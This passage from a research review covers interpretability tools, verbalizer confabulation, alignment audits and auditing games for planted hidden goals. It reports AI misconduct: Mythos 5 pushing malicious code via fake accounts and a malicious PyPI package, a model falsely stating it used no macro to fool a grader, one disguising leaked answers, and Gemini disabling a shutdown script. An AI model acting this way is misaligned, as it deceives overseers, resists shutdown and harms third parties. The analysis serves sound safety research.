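These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. With 50 tokens per transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would count about 5% of transcripts as aware by accident (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The low rate on real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer. Sampling can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 tokens covered so little of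 each long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare one test or condition with another.

The researchers could not check their measured rates of test awareness against the true rates, because nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable, since it might answer dishonestly or notice something in the transcript that it had missed the first time. The researchers instead changed conditions that ought to affect awareness. The measured rate was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

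Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way. Anthropic's published examples make this objection hard to dismiss. The judge counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as showing awareness of a test, but a model could recognise the format of a programming problem without concluding that someone is testing it. Other descriptions are more explicit, including one from the blackmail test that describes the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

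Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth by training Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tested how well other methods could predict the symbol from activations that came before it. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four datasets, the best of 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens 0.72, and the best activation oracle set-up 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers chose these versions after seeing the results, which inflates the scores.

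The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% on HarmBench, a safety test, so it mainly indicates whether the model noticed an exam-like format. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, but doing so would be the best available check on Anthropic's measurements.

### Confabulation

Verbalizers make up details, which researchers call confabulation. In its description of the rabbit couplet, the verbalizer quoted a line about "my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. The invented details are usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

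Specific claims are the least reliable. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, cite Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA, which show that 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens. They check what they can against the original text and try to confirm important findings with another method. These habits are sensible, but the evidence for them comes only from claims about the text. A safety team cares more about claims that a model is hiding something, and nobody has measured how often those are true.

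Independent tests on smaller open-weight models found higher error rates. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs released by Anthropic. A language model compared each claim with the text that had produced the activation and judged over 75% of the claims to be unsupported or contradicted. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true of the activation. For example, "the model plans to end with rabbit" could be accurate even if the prompt never mentions a rabbit.

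Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down, and the verbalizer correctly writes "horizontal". Right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and the verbalizer earns nothing for a true statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter and earns a reward. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower with this method but still high:

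| Model under study | Anthropic's released NLA | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score measures whether a text identifies an activation, when it should measure whether the text describes the activation truthfully. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the applicant is a dentist" whenever the loan model's activation represented religion, and never otherwise. The reconstructor would learn to rebuild the activation perfectly from that phrase, so the sentence would get an excellent score even though it told the bank something false.

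Zhang and Turner showed that training an NLA to reconstruct a model's internal states can leave its summaries mostly inaccurate. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B, one with the usual warm start and one with a warm start on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the two had almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked their claims against the text and rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as accurate, and 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's rate had been 21% before reinforcement learning. In another warm start, the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Training for reconstruction therefore discourages text that carries no information, but does little to discourage false claims that help with reconstruction.

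Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. For Anthropic's released Qwen NLA, the reconstruction clearly got worse for only about 2% of specific claims. This figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter, but it suggests that the general subject accounts for most of the score. In small artificial models whose contents Dingeto knew exactly, verbalizers and reconstructors also developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Most of that reliance disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor.

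Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the reconstructions were barely less accurate. This makes a code in the exact choice of words unlikely. The test would miss a code carried by the meaning, such as the mention of a dentist, because paraphrasing and translation preserve meaning.

The steering experiments are a better answer to the objection. If "mouse" had been a private code for something else, putting it into the description should not have made Opus write about a mouse. But this is evidence only that a few words in one description have their ordinary meaning, and each further claim needs its own test. Šekrst and Geld add that successful steering does not show what kind of state the researchers changed. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, that state could have been a belief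 about the reward or just a representation of the instructions.

### From what a model represents to why it acted

Even a true description may not explain a decision. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and found causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

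They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

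Like a probe, a verbalizer could show the bank that its loan model represented religion, but not that religion caused a refusal. Paired applications remain the direct test of causation and are cheap to run. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 prompt edits, cost one or two dollars.

Verbalizers are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, such as when a developer suspects that a model is hiding something. Researchers planted a motive in a model, and an auditing agent found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with under 3% without one. Other researchers have studied models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs trained on the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of the tokens examined in twelve such models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences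 with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and verbalized the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models. A verbalizer may be guessing partly from the hints, but these results suggest that a developer doesn't need to train a new NLA after every small change to a model.

The computation required limits how much of a transcript investigators can search. The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing every token of a one-million-token transcript from the Hugging Face attack would produce about 500 million tokens of text, much of it wrong in its details, so investigators would have to choose which passages to examine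 before they knew where the problem was.

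## Auditing a model for hidden problems before release

An alignment audit is an investigation, usually before release, into whether a model has unwanted goals or habits. Auditors combine ordinary testing with probes, features, verbalizers and the model's written reasoning, because one method can suggest a fault and another can check it.

### The steps of an audit

Auditors start by choosing which faults to look for. For the bank's loan model, the list might include discrimination by religion and a habit of agreeing with the loan officer. For a coding agent, it would include sabotage, cheating and hiding mistakes. The auditors then collect examples of the model's behaviour, often by having another language model hold many conversations with it and pick out the strange ones. When they find something suspicious, they examine the model's activations to form hypotheses about the cause. They test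 these hypotheses by changing the prompt or the activations, or by searching the training data for a source. Their report should state which faults and situations they did not test.

The investigation of the rigged calculator, in which Claude Opus 4.6 silently reported its own answer instead of the tool's, followed most of these steps. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. An auditor could reasonably suspect deception, and the verbalizer's descriptions did mention it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found those mentions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so they concluded that it had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supported this account. A planned lie and misplaced trust in its own arithmetic would have produced the same transcript, but a developer would need to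 fix them in different ways.

### The auditing game of 2025

How well audits work on ordinary models is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the faults they should find. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask other people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

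The planted goal was to please reward models. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, as a substitute for human judgement, and it can have flaws that the other model learns to exploit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of the target model built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

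An auditor needs no special tools to notice that a model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, but it is much harder to discover why the same model also avoids recommending doctors. Four teams tried to identify the model's hidden goal without being told what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the goal, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed.

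Four teams are too few to tell whether the weights or the data made the difference, but later work points to the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite experiments by Bricken and colleagues in which automated auditors succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on text that included the fake study, and failed when it had not. The autoencoder may mainly have helped the auditors search for documents that revealed the problem. Auditors of an ordinary model may have no such documents to find, because a fault can develop from many examples that look harmless on their own.

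### Auditing agents with verbalizers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with a verbalizer and a sparse autoencoder that they had trained only on general text. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the 2025 game. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the verbalizer and under 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

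In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the verbalizer over the response. Some of the resulting descriptions labeled the habit an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The verbalizer helped the agents find that connection but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

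The researchers trained the verbalizer on activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not normally have this guidance, and the choice of layer mattered because verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Searching the training data could also make the verbalizer unnecessary. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fake study, did well without the verbalizer. They did better than agents that could search all the data, because those agents assumed that the fault came from later training and spent most of their time searching that data.

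Repeating the audit would raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance, that figure would reach about 96% after twenty attempts (1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96). But the developer would have twenty reports, most of them wrong, and would have to test their claims to find out which were right.

### A benchmark of 56 altered models

Testing auditors on one planted goal gives little evidence of how they would do on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. For each version, the researchers taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version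 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and did not use activations. The prompts were in formats that can get around a model's training as an assistant. One format gives the model plain text to continue, another has it write the user's next message, and a third, called prefilling, supplies the first words of its answer.

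| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Plain text to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three prompt formats did no better than ordinary conversation. Petri's overall score does not show how much its effect varied between models. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised a model that deferred to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised one with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

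Five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Activation oracles were among the most helpful, while sparse autoencoders helped little. On models that were harder to audit, tools that had helped elsewhere often lowered the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes hardly used a tool, could not separate its useful output from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools. The benchmark appeared in February 2026, three months before natural language autoencoders, so it did not include them.

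The success rate also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. When the agent used a tool that combined a helper model with plain text for the audited model to continue, it succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. Much of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations, especially after the stronger training. Because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

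### Internal evidence in audits of Claude

In audits of real models, internal evidence has mostly helped to interpret behaviour that already looked wrong. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained why, so the line could have passed for a careless mistake. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

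In another episode, summarised in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an early version of the same model accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to use. It submitted the leaked value but widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features related to avoiding suspicion and to rationalising theft were active, and the verbalizer described a plan to cheat while "maintaining plausible deniability". The agreement between the two tools is reassuring, although both can reflect the same misleading pattern in the activations. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version. It was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own.

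Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, was roughly as aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its activations indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while it took them. This finding is useful for choosing a remedy, because clearer rules may not help a model that already represents itself as breaking them. However, Anthropic could not determine from it how far the recklessness could go.

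### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and ran Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model had acted without permission against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

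In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated. If it believed this, it was mistaken about its surroundings, and we would expect it to have held back whenever it recognised that real people would be harmed.

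AISI's researchers tested this by recreating the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model again frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

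A similar incident that Anthropic had analysed in September makes it easier to judge what internal evidence contributes. In a different exercise, a misconfiguration gave Mythos 5 internet access, although the model had been told it had none. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In July, Anthropic had described this and two other incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

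Behavioural experiments did the most to change that assessment. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from selected points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. The activations weakly suggested that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state or overstated its confidence. This evidence supports the same conclusion as the experiments, but would not have settled the question alone.

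Anthropic's audit before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated.

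AISI, too, found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. If it came from awareness, the models might not behave as well in real use.

Anthropic's audits now include a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model's internal recognition of a test influenced a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made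 the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because Anthropic would need both the direction and the size of the effect to correct the audit's results. Steering could help to estimate them. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising tests on nine alignment evaluations. Comparing misbehaviour with and without this steering gives an estimate of the effect, provided the steering changes little else.

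### What a clean audit proves

The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit would have found a fault if there had been one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, that an audit detects 60% of these faults, and that it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 40 of them pass. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 895 chance of being faulty, or about 4.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same calculation in general form, where *p* is the chance of a fault before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

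P(fault after a clean audit) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With the same 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, other detection rates give very different results:

| Detection rate (illustrative) | Chance of a fault after a clean audit | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.0% | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

At a detection rate of 15%, close to the best result for agents without training data in the game with the verbalizer, a clean audit hardly changes the estimated chance of a fault. The false-alarm rate affects the estimate after a clean audit much less than the detection rate does. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of sound models instead of 5%, the chance of a fault after a pass would rise only from 4.5% to 5.3%. False alarms matter a great deal when an audit does flag a model, so auditors need to confirm a suspicion before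 acting on it.

Developers cannot assume that an audit will find real faults at the rate measured in a benchmark. AuditBench's results for the same 14 behaviours varied widely depending on how the models had learned them, and a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may resemble none of the planted ones. Researchers know when they have missed a planted fault, but they learn about a missed natural fault only if it later causes an incident or someone finds it another way. The detection rate may also fall if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. A fault may appear only in circumstances that nobody thought to create, as happened with Mythos 5.

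The bank is in a better position if it has a short list of specific faults to rule out. It could use different methods to train several copies of its loan model to penalise religious applicants, mix them with unaltered copies, and see which ones its auditors flag. The results would give the bank a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for this fault, but almost no information about faults missing from the list.

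### Nanda's argument about deception

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that better tools are unlikely to remove this uncertainty. Writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says that current lines of research, with or without interpretability, will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools make errors, and there is no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. They can provide evidence that a model is deceptive, but showing that deception is absent is much harder, because it may be in a part of the model the tools do not capture. For example, it could be in the large unexplained share of an attribution graph.

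Even a positive finding might not persuade other people. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* was somewhat sceptical that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without behavioural evidence. The Mythos 5 incidents fit that view, since most of the evidence came from experiments on behaviour.

Nanda still sees a role for interpretability, because a sufficiently intelligent system could also get around tests of its behaviour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as "a big convert to probes" and called for developers to combine different checks, even though each is imperfect. The illustrative example supports this approach. A clean result from a second audit with the same error rates would lower the chance of a fault from 4.5% to about 1.9% if the two audits' mistakes were independent. The second audit would add nothing if it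 missed exactly the same faults as the first.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely". It bases this on four weaker claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One comes from the alignment assessment. The others rest on experience with earlier models, on training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, and on the particular training that the models received. The stronger conclusion is reasonable only if the four claims do not all depend on the same mistaken assumption. One assumption the report lists is that evaluation awareness is no more common than Anthropic thinks. If that is wrong, it could weaken several kinds of evidence at once.

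Anthropic found a shared weakness of this kind when it checked whether its monitors would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed it, because that reasoning led them to the same conclusion as the model, that the environment was simulated. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a general-release model, would have blocked the attack.

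## How near the research is to its own goals

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5 missed a serious fault. By the company's timetable, such misses should soon be uncommon. In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within 5 to 10 years the field would have an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

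### How to test the two forecasts

"By 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last, so in December 2026 Anthropic has between a few weeks and a year left. Whether its tools detect "most" problems is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. A developer could calculate the share in retrospect by recording what its interpretability tools flagged before release, waiting a year, and checking how many of the serious faults found by any method the tools had caught. To count as reliable, the tools would also have to produce the same findings when a second team used them and leave most sound models unflagged.

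Auditing games are the nearest substitute, and their results fall well short of the goal. Even with a verbalizer, agents missed a planted motive in most attempts, and the most successful tool on AuditBench didn't use activations. Anthropic has stronger auditors than those experiments used, so it may detect more of these problems. But Mythos 5's willingness to attack real targets would count as a miss, and it was the sort of problem the goal was about.

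The "MRI" Amodei described would have to do more, because it is meant to have a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. A fair test would therefore include models that someone has tried to repair, and the examiner would have to determine whether the repair removed the fault or only hid it.

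In one small example of this, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained open-weight model with the same neuron in the original. They used the differences to build auditing methods that find trained-in behaviour, such as a backdoor, from the weights. But a developer looking for a fault that arose in the original training has no earlier copy without the fault to compare with. The bet runs until sometime between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to call it lost.

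### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would instead choose problems whose solution would make very capable AI safer, and judge its methods by whether they helped.

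In the summary of the announcement, Nanda and the team give three reasons for the timing. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study behaviour that used to be hypothetical. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. And most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

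The disappointment came largely from sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 studying. At first the team measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on the change, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year's work. The team learned much more once it compared autoencoders with simpler methods on specific tasks. The autoencoders mostly did worse, except when the researchers didn't know what they were looking for.

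It now recommends that every project have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks the real goal. A proxy can still mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss any strategic deception.

Nanda and colleagues' favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations while the tests ran. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

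The 8% result shows that the 0% result was unreliable, but 8% may not be the model's true rate. If the subtracted direction contains concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, the steering might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it happened here.

Another of their examples used no activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models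 occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may hold only for Gemini. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called this kind of investigation "model biology" and said its purpose was to tell people whether behaviour that looks worrying should concern them.

Does this amount to giving up? "In a strictly technical sense yes," the team answers, though it thinks nearly complete reverse engineering isn't necessary for safety. It also concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and reports disagreement among its own members about how much of it to do. Its advice is to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether the findings are real. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the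 vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.​

The point about Newton and Darwin matters more for the longer-term bet than for the 2027 goal, because a method for diagnosing very advanced models may depend on theory that nobody can yet connect to a specific task. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

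### Anthropic's turn to present-day safety work

Anthropic's team made a similar move for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team used to aim for full understanding, by breaking a network into interpretable parts and then explaining how they interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at broader levels of description than individual components.

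Lindsey starts from the need for this research, whereas Nanda's team started from disappointment with it. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, monitors that read activations will have to do some of the work that text monitors do now.

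Recent incidents have created a second demand, because Anthropic has to find the cause and explain it publicly when a model attacks a real system or covers up a forbidden action. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" or which circumstances drove its decision, and that interpretability is suited to both questions. Anthropic also wants to predict how its training will affect the alignment of future models.

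These are good reasons to want better tools, but they don't show that the tools can work. In the Mythos 5 investigations, experiments on the model's behaviour contributed more than studying its activations did. Still, neither team has abandoned the 2027 goal, which is to detect problems and doesn't require a complete account of the network. Working on real faults may well bring that goal closer. The "MRI" is more doubtful, because it may need a general theory of how models work, and two of the best-equipped teams are now putting less effort into finding one.

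### Whether full understanding is possible

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and criticised the research community for letting one approach dominate for years. He had argued in a 2025 article that the search for mechanisms was misguided. In his view, a large network is a complex system that can't be reduced to a manageable list of mechanisms, and researchers would do better to study it from the top down.

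In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford professor Christopher Potts answers a version of that argument. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't address Lillicrap and Kording's worry that what a network has learned may not compress into anything a person could follow.

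Potts is more convincing on whether the research has been useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's outputs and used it to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, later helped researchers improve a different family of language models. These discoveries made models more capable, but on safety Potts concedes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here." His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its circuits.

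Some candidates have appeared since Potts wrote that in August 2025. The subtraction experiment on Sonnet 4.5 exposed a misleading safety test, and a verbalizer helped Anthropic trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. Neither required anyone to understand the whole model. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such testing starts to fail.

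Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao thinks claims that the aim is dead are exaggerated, and cites progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network. The argument for persisting is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The rigged calculator shows the appeal of this, since a developer couldn't tell from the transcript alone which fault to fix. Gao has yet to show that researchers can find circuits of this quality in the largest models, for the faults that matter.

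### The dispute over superposition

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks full understanding may be much nearer than either side assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers can read most neurons directly and that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. If so, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle a network before studying it.

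Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture. With ordinary later improvements, but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would lead one to expect more unrelated concepts per neuron.

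Cammarata also withdraws an interpretation he helped introduce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there to recover later. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. It was the only such circuit the pair showed, and he knows of no other published example.

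For language models, the essay offers a rough audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, although it used an older model and weaker tools.

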